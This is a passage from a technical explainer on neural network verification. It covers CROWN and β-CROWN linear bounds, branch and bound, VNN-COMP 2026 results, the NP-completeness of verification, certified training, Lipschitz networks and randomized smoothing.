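The two x₂ terms cancel, which interval arithmetic could not account for. Since x₁ is at most 1, y is at most 3, which is better than 4 but still above 2.5. The remaining error comes from relaxing each ReLU separately.

Like interval arithmetic, CROWN is sound and incomplete. It needs no optimisation solver, because the maximum of a linear formula over a box has a simple closed form. Its running time is polynomial, growing as m²n³ for m layers of n neurons, whereas complete methods take exponential time in the worst case. For a seven-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, Zhang and colleagues needed about 17 seconds on one processor core to compute a distance within which an image's classification provably doesn't change.

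The slope a of the lower line matters for other specifications, such as y ≥ −0.5. The standard rule in CROWN picks slope 1 here, so y ≥ z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. A slope of 0 gives y ≥ 0, the exact minimum. The optimised form, α-CROWN, gives every unstable neuron its own slope and adjusts it by gradient ascent, much as networks are trained. *Fast and Complete* (2020) uses this to tighten bounds quickly on graphics processors (GPUs). Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so poor optimisation makes the result looser but never unsound. Optimising the slopes can't improve the bound of 3 in the example, because that bound uses only the upper lines, which have no adjustable slope.

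The gap between such bounds and the truth can be large on trained networks too. Tjeng and colleagues compared the exact distance to the nearest misclassified image with the distances that several incomplete methods could certify. When distance was measured as the largest change to any pixel, the best of these methods certified less than half of the true value. For a network that tolerates changes of up to 0.1, it would certify only about 0.05. The networks were small and not trained to be easy to verify, and the comparison predates α-CROWN.

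### Branch and bound

Branch and bound closes this gap by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one. If a case's bound satisfies the specification, the verifier closes that case. If not, it splits the case again, unless it has found a counterexample. Mixed-integer solvers work this way internally, with a linear program as the bounding step. Dedicated network verifiers typically use the much faster linear bounds instead. In the example, the search goes as follows:

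- **No split:** y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3, which is too high, so the verifier splits on h₁.
- **h₁ off:** y = h₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 1 ≤ 2. This case is proved.
- **h₁ on:** y ≤ z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3, so the verifier splits on h₂.
- **Both on:** y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2. This case is proved.
- **h₁ on, h₂ off:** y = z₁ = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. This case is proved.

The three proved cases cover every input, so y is at most 2. Since y = 2 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the maximum is 2.

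When both neurons are on, their ReLUs are linear, so h₁ and h₂ can be written in terms of the inputs. These formulas preserve the correlation between the neurons, and x₂ cancels exactly. Interval arithmetic still gives 4 after the split because it never uses the formulas. Assuming that h₁ is on did not lower the bound at all, so the verifier had to split again. In the worst case, every unstable neuron doubles the number of cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth on all networks.

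Branch and bound is sound whenever its bounds are sound and its cases cover all inputs. Completeness depends on the bounding step. In the earlier example with the specification y ≥ −0.5, y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ when both neurons are on. Plain linear propagation uses the conditions z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 to simplify the ReLUs but not to restrict the inputs, so it minimizes 2x₁ over the whole input square and gets −2. The true minimum in this case is 0, because z₁ and z₂ are both nonnegative. The bound of −2 is too low to prove the specification, and no ReLU is left to split.

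A linear program would include the conditions as constraints, but solving one for every case is slow. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, build them into the propagation instead. Where z₁ and z₂ cannot be negative, subtracting non-negative multiples of them can only lower a quantity, so

y ≥ y − β₁z₁ − β₂z₂, for all β₁, β₂ ≥ 0.

With β₁ = β₂ = 1, the right-hand side is 2x₁ − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 0, the exact minimum. Any non-negative multipliers give a sound bound, and the verifier uses gradient ascent to find good ones together with the slopes from α-CROWN. Wang and colleagues report that this method made complete verification up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with linear programs.

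A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. In the example, linear bounds give y ≤ 4/3 when x₁ ≤ 0 and y ≤ 8/3 when x₁ ≥ 0. Splitting the x₁ ≥ 0 half again at x₂ = 0 gives an upper bound of exactly 2.5 on both sides, which is just enough to complete the proof. Input splitting works best with few inputs, as in ACAS Xu, and images have far too many for it.

Splitting inputs can also fail to prove a true specification that splitting ReLUs can prove. Suppose the specification were y ≤ 2, which is true. Any box around the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1, however small, contains points where z₂ is positive and points where it is negative, so the relaxation of h₂ keeps the bound slightly above 2 and the search never ends. Splitting the ReLUs proved the same specification in three cases.

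### How current tools combine the parts

Most tools first search for a counterexample, usually by following the network's gradient from several starting points towards inputs that might violate the specification. If they find none, they calculate bounds on the network's outputs, using a method that is fast to compute. They split the problem into smaller cases only if those bounds are too loose to prove the specification.

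Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe thirteen verifiers. One of them, SuperSimple, stops before splitting, to show how many problems can be solved without it. It would answer "unknown" on the two-neuron example. Some of the others differ mainly in how they represent sets of values and what they split.

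| Tool | Bounds | Splits on | Additional methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with optimised slopes and multipliers | ReLUs or inputs | Cutting planes; mixed-integer solver for smaller networks |
| NeuralSAT | Relaxations of the network; linear programs | ReLUs | Clause learning |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | Inputs in small problems, ReLUs in larger networks | Bounds that account for rounding on CPUs |
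| CORA | Zonotopes | Inputs and neurons together | Shrinking the set of possibly unsafe inputs |
| nnenum | Star sets at several levels of precision | ReLUs | Linear programs |
| SuperSimple | Linear bounds with optimised slopes | Nothing | Gradient search for counterexamples |

A zonotope describes each neuron's value as a centre plus a sum of error terms. Different neurons can share error terms, so the zonotope preserves some of the correlation between their values. In the example, a standard zonotope also gives an upper bound of 3. A star set describes the possible values using linear inequalities on a shared set of variables, and it can be exact if the verifier splits every unstable ReLU.

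Cutting planes tighten a relaxation without splitting. A cut is an extra inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some points in the relaxation violate. In the example, h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 is such a cut. We can check it in each of the four combinations of on and off, and it gives y ≤ 2. Relaxing one ReLU at a time can't produce this cut, because it constrains two neurons jointly. Useful cuts are hard to find in a network with thousands of neurons. BICCOS, a method in α,β-CROWN, derives them from combinations of ReLU states that the search has already ruled out.

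NeuralSAT follows the DPLL(T) procedure from the payment example. It uses a true-or-false variable for the state of each ReLU and replaces the arithmetic solver with a bounding procedure. In the two-neuron network, assuming that h₁ is off leads to a contradiction whatever the state of h₂, so NeuralSAT could learn the clause "h₁ is on". In a larger network, a learned clause typically rules out a combination of several states, and it remains valid in every other branch. Reluplex uses a related technique. If a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but already follows from the first five, Reluplex undoes the last three together.

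Using the specification to shrink the input region can also avoid splits. In the example, y ≤ x₁ + 2, so any input with y > 2.5 must have x₁ > 0.5. Restricting x₁ to between 0.5 and 1 keeps z₁ and z₂ between −0.5 and 2. The upper lines become 0.8z + 0.4, and the new bound is y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4, which proves the specification without splitting.

CORA similarly encloses the possibly unsafe inputs over repeated rounds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) quotes the developers of α,β-CROWN as saying that their tool gained a related feature, which can cut running time by more than half on some control problems. For the specification y ≤ 2, however, each round of shrinking halves the remaining strip of x₁ values but never eliminates it, so a complete verifier still needs splits.

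Most of these tools run on GPUs. Computing linear bounds consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, and the cases in a search are independent of one another, so a GPU can bound many of them at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin put the number at up to hundreds of thousands in a single pass. Linear programs are much harder to run in parallel, which is a large part of β-CROWN's advantage.

Memory then becomes the constraint. The weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take about 4 gigabytes, and computing the bounds requires more matrices of coefficients. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the adjustable slopes of individual neurons took the largest share of memory during complete verification. Dividing the weights between two GPUs therefore helps less than one might expect.

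As with SMT solvers, trusting a verdict also means trusting the tool's code. Ladner and colleagues include Vibecheck, which its developers produced over two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. They also include SobolBox, which can report a property as proved from sampled outputs. Its developer describes such results as high-confidence but unsound. Another entrant, ACT, checks its own bounds by running the network on sample inputs, and if any neuron's value falls outside its computed range, the verifier has a bug.

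## How far network verification reaches and why it stops

In July 2026, thirteen verifiers competed on 3,373 problems in the main track of VNN-COMP. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. According to Ladner and colleagues, it proved 1,982 specifications and found counterexamples to another 1,182. It left 209 problems, about 6%, unsolved.

In 205 of the 209 unsolved problems, the network classifies images or detects objects in them, and every pixel may vary. The main track also has seven benchmarks (sets of related problems) in which at most 30 input values may vary. α,β-CROWN solved all but one of their 1,471 problems, 1,080 of which come from a single benchmark.

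The table lists α,β-CROWN's results on twelve benchmarks, roughly in order of effective input dimension, the number of input values that may vary. "Robustness" here means local robustness to small changes in the pixels. Time limits marked with a tilde are averages over the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Property | Parameters | Free inputs | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
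| Two-level lattice | Output stays above or below a given number | 17,000–67 million | 2 | ~10 min | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | Rules for collision-avoidance advice | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| cGAN | Generated image shows a vehicle at the requested distance | 500,000–68 million | 5 | ~17 min | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| SafeNLP | Every point in a box around a sentence gets the same class | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
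| NN4Sys | Limited error, or larger output for larger input | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | ~2 min | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| CORA | Robustness | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | ~30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Vision transformers | Robustness | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | Robustness | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| MetaRoom | Same class after a tiny camera movement | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | ~3.5 min | 93 | 6 | 1 |
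| TinyImageNet | Robustness | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | Robustness | 905,000–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 | Robustness | 138 million | up to 150,528 | ~20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

ACAS Xu shows progress most clearly because its networks and ten properties date from the 2017 Reluplex experiments. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 problems within the 116-second limit per problem. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 46. Some of the speedup comes from faster hardware, since all three tools ran on a GPU.

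Progress from one competition to the next is harder to measure. Kaulen and colleagues report seven ranked tools and 16 benchmarks in the main track in 2025, compared with 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in 2026. The set of problems changes each year, so the totals are not comparable. Ladner and colleagues list benchmarks for tracking yearly progress as one idea for future competitions.

### Why free inputs matter more than parameters

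A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers have about a fiftieth as many parameters as the TinyImageNet network and a third as many inputs, yet α,β-CROWN left 39% of the transformer problems unsolved and only 12% of the TinyImageNet ones. It solved every problem on the lattice networks, the largest of which have 67 million parameters, although that figure overstates their complexity because many of the weights are zero.

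Geometry explains much of this. Consider one layer of 300 ReLUs that receives two inputs. Each ReLU switches between off and on along a straight line in the input plane, and 300 lines cut a plane into at most 45,151 pieces. Only that many combinations of on and off can occur, out of 2^300. In general, k ReLUs in one layer with n inputs allow at most

C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, n)

combinations, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from k. For 300 ReLUs and five inputs, this is about 20 billion. With 300 inputs or more, all 2^300 can occur. Deeper networks allow more combinations, but for a fixed depth and number of inputs the count still grows only polynomially with the width of the layers. Extra parameters make each bound slower to compute, whereas extra free inputs can multiply the number of cases.

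The size of the input region also matters, so a high input dimension does not always make a problem hard. In MetaRoom, 5,376 pixel values may vary, but only as much as they do when a camera moves by around ten micrometres or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. Tools solved 99 of the 100 problems, probably because ranges that narrow leave few ReLUs undecided. The VGG-16 specifications range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 values, so the 18 proofs do not show that the network tolerates visible changes to a whole photograph.

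Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. Suppose a neuron's value z always lies between 1 and 3, so its ReLU is stable. But z also equals 2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z), which contains two ReLUs that can each be on or off. The ReluSplitter benchmark contains networks made harder to verify by turning stable neurons into unstable ones in a similar way. α,β-CROWN still solved all 120 problems in the benchmark, but SuperSimple, which never splits a problem into cases, solved only 52.

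Counterexamples remain easier to find than proofs when many inputs can vary. No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign specifications, but α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of them. One benchmark outside the main track has 1.2 million free inputs, and four tools refuted all six of its specifications.

### How the choice of problems shapes the results

The percentages in the table describe harder images, so they don't estimate how often verification succeeds on a typical one. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers, α,β-CROWN's developers left out images that plain linear bounds could verify, or verify easily. For the transformers, they also removed any image for which an attack with 1,000 random restarts found a counterexample.

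This second filter removed the known counterexamples, leaving little in the benchmark that could expose a wrong proof. ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer specifications, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN, the next highest. The organisers penalised ACT for ten results on other benchmarks, so its 200 proofs need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

Time limits also affect the results. Each benchmark normally has a total budget of six hours, so a benchmark with many problems allows little time for each. In tests for a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, Konstantin Kaulen allowed more time and didn't filter the problems. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image, and only 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out. The benchmark takes 30% of its 60 problems from those timeouts, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the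 60 in the competition.

Timeouts can make a more robust network look less robust. Two of Kaulen's networks differ mainly in width. The wider one classified more test images correctly (85.4% against 83.5%), but α,β-CROWN certified its decisions on fewer of them (60.3% against 66.0%). It also timed out on more images for the wider network (14.3% against 6.6%). The difference in timeouts is larger than the difference in certified images, so with unlimited time the verifier might certify more images for the wider network.

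### Why no known method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The first half of their proof shows that the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence that can be checked quickly. Here, "yes" means that the specification has a counterexample, and the evidence is a list of which ReLUs are on for it. Fixing those states leaves a linear problem, so a standard algorithm can quickly confirm that a counterexample exists.

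The second half shows that verification is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. It does so by turning any instance of 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. One way to build the network is as follows, with each input between 0 (false) and 1 (true):

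- For the clause above, one ReLU computes max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃). With inputs of 0 and 1, this gives 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
- The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these clause units. It reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
- For each input, two more ReLUs compute max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1). This is zero at 0 and at 1, and positive everywhere in between. The second output, y₂, adds up these values, so it is zero only if every input is exactly true or false.

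The specification requires that y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 never hold together. Any counterexample is a solution of the formula, and if none exists, the formula has no solution. A complete verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe verifying networks with smooth activation functions as at least as hard, with the exact complexity still an open question.

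The SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP uses networks of this form. Its 100 random formulas have up to 100 variables and at most five clauses per variable, and half have a solution. Four tools solved all 100 problems. Three others, ACT, NNV and n2v, found all 50 solutions but proved at most one of the 50 unsolvable cases. This reflects a general asymmetry, because when a network has no counterexample, nobody knows a method that always gives a short proof of that.

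NP-completeness describes the worst case, so it doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. SAT solvers face the same worst case, yet they found solutions to the formula with 486,193 variables mentioned earlier. A network with k undecided ReLUs has up to 2^k cases to check, but searches on trained networks are often much smaller. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists search trees of only 163 to 2,535 subproblems for five image classifiers. The size of the search depends largely on how tight the bounds are.

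### The convex relaxation barrier

Once the ranges of the neurons are fixed, a verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately cannot get a tighter bound than the one given by the triangles from the previous section. For an unstable neuron, the triangle is the smallest convex region that contains every possible pair of z and max(0, z), so any other convex relaxation of that neuron must contain the whole triangle. Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019.

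In the two-neuron example, the triangles gave an upper bound of 3, although the true maximum is 2, and three cases were enough to remove the error. Now suppose we place 100 copies of that network side by side, each with its own two inputs, and add up their outputs. The combined network has only 200 ReLUs. Its true maximum is 200, and the triangles give an upper bound of 300. To prove that the total never exceeds 250, a verifier has to remove the error from at least 50 copies in every branch of its search. Each copy takes three cases, so the search needs at least 3^50 cases, or about 7 × 10^23.

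Constraints on several neurons at once, such as the cut h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 from the previous section, avoid this. With one such cut for each copy, the verifier can show that the total is at most 200 without splitting anything. Researchers have developed general methods of this kind. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, explains that treating a layer's activation functions together preserves more of the relations among neurons, and credits Singh and colleagues with doing this for zonotopes in 2019.

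The difficulty is choosing which neurons to combine. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and most of them will not improve the bound.

### Attempts to extend the reach

Each undecided ReLU can double a verifier's work, so a verifier that runs a thousand times faster may handle only about ten more of them in the same time. Cutting the running time by 30% may add only about half a ReLU. Most recent improvements are useful savings of this limited kind, but tighter bounds can remove whole branches of the search.

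Ren and colleagues reduce the number of subproblems that a verifier must bound. As the verifier splits more ReLUs along one branch, the bound usually improves until it proves the case. In five networks, the bound got no worse in at least 96.6% of splits. A verifier can therefore split several ReLUs at once, check whether the bound now proves the case, and then use binary search to find the earliest split at which the proof succeeds. On 500 problems with digits and small photographs, this reduced the average time by 17% to 30%.

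Using more GPUs helps mainly with memory. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the storage of a network's weights between two GPUs, peak memory on each fell by 34% to 39% for wide networks without case splitting, and the bounds stayed exactly the same. Peak memory did not fall during a search with case splitting because of the memory used by the adjustable slopes, which was about 1.5 gigabytes for a digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights. They suggest dividing the slopes next, and also giving different parts of the input region to different GPUs.

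Another approach reuses parts of earlier proofs, which is attractive when one specification leads to many similar problems. For example, an attacker who may change any three pixels of a 28 by 28 image has about 80 million sets of pixels to choose from. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, study a method that stores a template, a box of neuron values at some layer k. The verifier proves once that every point in this box leads to the correct class. For each later problem, it computes bounds up to layer k and checks whether they lie inside the box. If they do, the proof is complete and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

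The possible gain is easy to calculate. If a network has L layers of equal cost and a fraction ρ of the problems match a template, the speedup is

1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L),

where c is the relative cost of making and checking templates. With seven layers, a template after layer 2 and half of the problems matching, the speedup is at most 1.56 even if c is zero. If few problems match, the verifier becomes slower.

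Das and colleagues explain why matches can be rare. If a neuron is unstable in one of the problems that a template covers, it must also be unstable in the template. Different choices of pixels often make different neurons unstable, so a template that covers many problems has many unstable neurons. Its bounds are then too loose to prove anything. Adding more templates doesn't solve this, because making and checking them takes time. Their tool, FastCert, first tests a small sample of problems and skips templates where they are unlikely to help. On average, it ran 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method.

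### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. A transformer represents a text or image as a sequence of tokens, and its attention layers update each token with a weighted average of values from all the tokens. To get the weights, an attention layer computes a score for each token and applies the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials so that the weights add up to one.

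Softmax attention weights always sum to 1, but a verifier's bounds can easily lose that fact. Suppose two tokens have scores that each vary between −1 and 1. Either weight can then lie anywhere between 0.12 and 0.88. If both tokens have the value 10, the weighted average is exactly 10 whatever the scores are. A verifier that keeps a separate range for each weight computes only that the result lies between 2.4 and 17.6. Linear bounds can preserve some of the connection between the weights, but the verifier must still relax the exponentials and the division.

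Attention also multiplies varying quantities by each other, both to compute the scores and to apply the weights. If a and b each vary between −1 and 1, the tightest convex relaxation of their product allows any value between −1 and 1 at a = b = 0, where the true product is 0. Splitting helps less than it does with a ReLU, which becomes exactly linear once its state is fixed. Halving the ranges of a and b only reduces the largest error to a quarter. Researchers have worked on better relaxations for years. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) mentions DeepT, a method for certifying large transformers, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) is a more recent attempt.

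The two vision transformers in VNN-COMP are small and simplified. One has two layers and divides each 32 by 32 image into four patches, and the other has three layers and divides it into sixteen. Their developers replaced layer normalization, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalization, which is linear once training ends. The networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. For 123 pairs of a network and an image, α,β-CROWN proved that changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 of the brightness range cannot change the network's decision.

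SafeNLP tests verification on language, but its proofs do not cover the transformer. Sentence-BERT, a language model, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies a version of the list reduced to 30 numbers. One of the network's two tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The developers generated variations of each sentence, computed their representations and drew the smallest box around them. Verifiers then checked whether the network gives every point in the box the right class. A proof covers any sentence that Sentence-BERT places inside the box, but it does not show that a new paraphrase will land there. Even for these boxes, the verifier α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 61% of the specifications.

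*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an attempt to verify a complete language model, GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and 12 transformer layers. For a given prompt, the aim is to show that small changes to the numbers representing the prompt don't change the model's most likely next token. The method approximates the model using its derivatives near the prompt and adds an error allowance, scaled by a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5 and changes of up to 0.002, it certified 54% of 50 prompts, but some results at this setting were unsound. Raising the multiplier to 2 reduced the rate to 40%, with no unsound results among the cases tested.

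A multiplier chosen this way is not a deductive certificate. An allowance of that size was large enough in tests on 150 combinations of prompt and distance for GPT-2 and 300 for a smaller model, but a proof would have to show that it is large enough for every point in the region. Even a valid proof would not cover replacing a single word in the prompt, because GPT-2's representations of different words typically differ by much more than 0.002.

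## Certificates for inputs with thousands of correlated features

The verifiers in the previous two sections analyse a finished network, whatever its weights are. A developer who controls training can instead train a network that is easy to bound. Another option is to leave the network unchanged and certify the majority vote of its answers on many noisy copies of the input. When nobody can formally describe the inputs to a whole system, the only available bounds usually come from random tests.

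### Training a network to be easy to bound

Interval arithmetic is fast, but in ordinary networks its errors grow from layer to layer until the bounds are useless. For each training image, interval-bound training passes the box of all images within ε through the network as intervals, which gives a lower bound on the correct class's score and an upper bound on every other class's score. It computes the training loss from these bounds, so training adjusts the weights to make the correct class score highest even in the computed worst case.

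Such training tends to produce networks with less of the cancellation that made the interval bound too high in the two-neuron example. This probably reduces accuracy somewhat, because subtracting overlapping features from each other is a useful way to pick out detail.

Surprisingly, training with tighter linear bounds gives worse networks. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) cite the explanation that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

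Recent methods combine intervals with attacks. An attack searches the box for an image with a high loss, so it gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas intervals give an upper bound. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the two. This average is not a valid bound in either direction, but it doesn't need to be, because a verifier such as α,β-CROWN checks the trained network separately. SABR computes intervals only for a small box around an image that an attack found. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, adds a teacher network with the same architecture, trained only against attacks. The student network learns to give attacked images the class probabilities that the teacher gives the originals.

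The usual test is CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three color values per pixel, which gives 3,072 input values. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change of up to ε per value alters the predicted class. The table combines results from Melis and colleagues with those of Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, who retuned several older methods in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026).

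| ε | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| 2/255 | SABR, retuned | 82.0% | 64.1% |
| 2/255 | SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% |
| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| 8/255 | Original interval training, retuned | 51.0% | 35.4% |

Training for certification makes AD-CERT's students less accurate than their teachers. At 2/255, the teacher classifies 88.7% of ordinary test images correctly and the student 79.2%. At 8/255, the figures are 73.6% and 53.7%. Training the teachers to resist attacks had already lowered their accuracy. Networks trained for accuracy alone exceed 95% on CIFAR-10, about 40 percentage points above the student at 8/255.

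In return, a verifier can prove that the student is robust on most images. The student withstood a standard set of attacks on 68.4% of images, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 65.1%, so only about 3% remain undecided. On the teachers, α,β-CROWN failed to prove robustness for any of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each. The 2/255 teacher may well be more robust than the student, since it withstood the same attacks on 72.4% of images.

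Progress at the larger radius has almost stopped. After Kaulen and colleagues retuned the original interval training method from the late 2010s, its certified accuracy was within half a point of AD-CERT's, a difference they treat as ordinary variation between training runs. SortNet has a much larger lead, of more than four points. The output of each SortNet unit cannot change by more than the largest change among its inputs, which suits this measure of distance. At 2/255, however, SortNet does worse than the other methods.

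Each proof is a deductive certificate for one image, but certified accuracy is a statistical estimate from 10,000 test images, accurate to about one percentage point if the images are a fair sample. Researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images, which makes the estimate too high. When Kaulen and colleagues instead chose the settings at 2/255 using a held-out fifth of the training images, every method did worse, though the smaller training set may account for part of the drop.

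### Limiting how much a network can amplify a change

Lipschitz networks are easy to bound because of how their layers are built. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance r never moves its output by more than L·r. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this yields a certificate. Let M be the gap between a classifier's highest score and the runner-up. If the list of scores moves by a distance s, the gap between two of them changes by at most √2·s. The class therefore cannot change within the radius

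R = M / (√2·L).

With L = 1 and a gap of 1, R is about 0.71. Running the network once gives M, so the certificate requires almost no extra computation.

Finding a small enough L is the difficult part. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. For a ReLU, it is 1. If each of fifty layers can double a change, the bound is 2^50, or about 10^15. The network's true constant is usually far smaller, because no single change receives the maximum stretch in every layer, but it is hard to compute.

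Orthogonal matrices, such as rotations, avoid the problem. They preserve all lengths, so a network can stack any number of them and keep a constant of 1. One way to guarantee that W is orthogonal is to compute it as the matrix exponential of θ minus its transpose, where θ can be any square matrix. Training can then adjust θ freely, and W stays orthogonal. In two dimensions, θ minus its transpose contains a single free number t, and the exponential is a rotation by the angle t.

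A constant of 1 doesn't by itself produce useful certificates, because the scores may be very close together. Training therefore uses a loss that rewards a wide gap between them. Brau and colleagues note that the certificate concerns stability, not correctness. If the network confidently classifies a truck as a ship, the certificate guarantees that it will also classify every image within R of that one as a ship.

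Attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, because they multiply parts of the input by each other. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use a transformer-like layout without attention. To combine information from neighbouring positions, their network shifts some features by one position, which only reorders the numbers and so preserves lengths. They prove that if images wrap around at the edges, the only single-channel convolutions that preserve all distances are shifts, possibly with a change of sign.

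Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger helped little. LipNeXt has 1 to 2 billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Hu and colleagues report that it improves certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. Networks this large can be certified this way, but a certificate with a Euclidean radius of 1 guarantees little about changes to every pixel of a large photograph.

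### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing doesn't require any knowledge of the weights. It takes any classifier f and defines a new one, g. For an input x, g returns the class that f chooses most often when every value of x receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if this class has a probability of at least p, and p is above 1/2, then g's answer cannot change within the Euclidean radius

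R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Suppose f answers "dog" on a set D of noisy images that has probability p. Moving the original image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy images, which may lower D's probability. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that, among all sets with probability p, the one that loses the most is a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to the movement. For a half-space, only the coordinate along the movement matters, so a problem in thousands of dimensions reduces to one dimension. The half-space's probability after the movement is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above 1/2 exactly when r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

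Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so a program estimates it:

1. It classifies a small number of noisy copies, say 100, and picks the most common class.
2. It classifies a large number of fresh copies and counts how many fall in that class.
3. From the count, it computes a lower bound on p that holds with a chosen confidence.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, it reports R. Otherwise, it declines to answer.

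Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same class. If the true probability of that class were p, a unanimous result would have probability p^100,000. Setting this equal to an allowed error rate of 0.001 gives p = 0.99993. Then Φ⁻¹(p) is 3.81 and R is about 1.9, the largest radius possible with these settings. If only 99% of the copies agree, R drops to about 1.1. A hundred times as many samples, again unanimous, would raise R only to about 2.4.

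This certificate combines deduction with sampling. The theorem covers every image within R, including one chosen by an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Only p comes from a sample, which the program itself draws from an exactly known distribution. The error rate of 0.001 applies to each image, so on average at most one in a thousand certificates should be wrong.

However, the guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies of an input, not to the original network. A deployed system has to classify many such copies for each input, and it loses accuracy if the noise hides information the network uses.

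### What the number of pixels does to the radius

A ball of radius R contains a cube that extends R/√d in each direction, where d is the number of input values, so a certified Euclidean radius of R also covers changes of up to R/√d to every value. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that this conversion can achieve state-of-the-art per-pixel certificates. A radius of 1.9 guarantees that the class stays the same when every value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by up to nearly 9/255, but the limit falls to about 1.25/255 for a 224 by 224 color photograph, which has 150,528 values.

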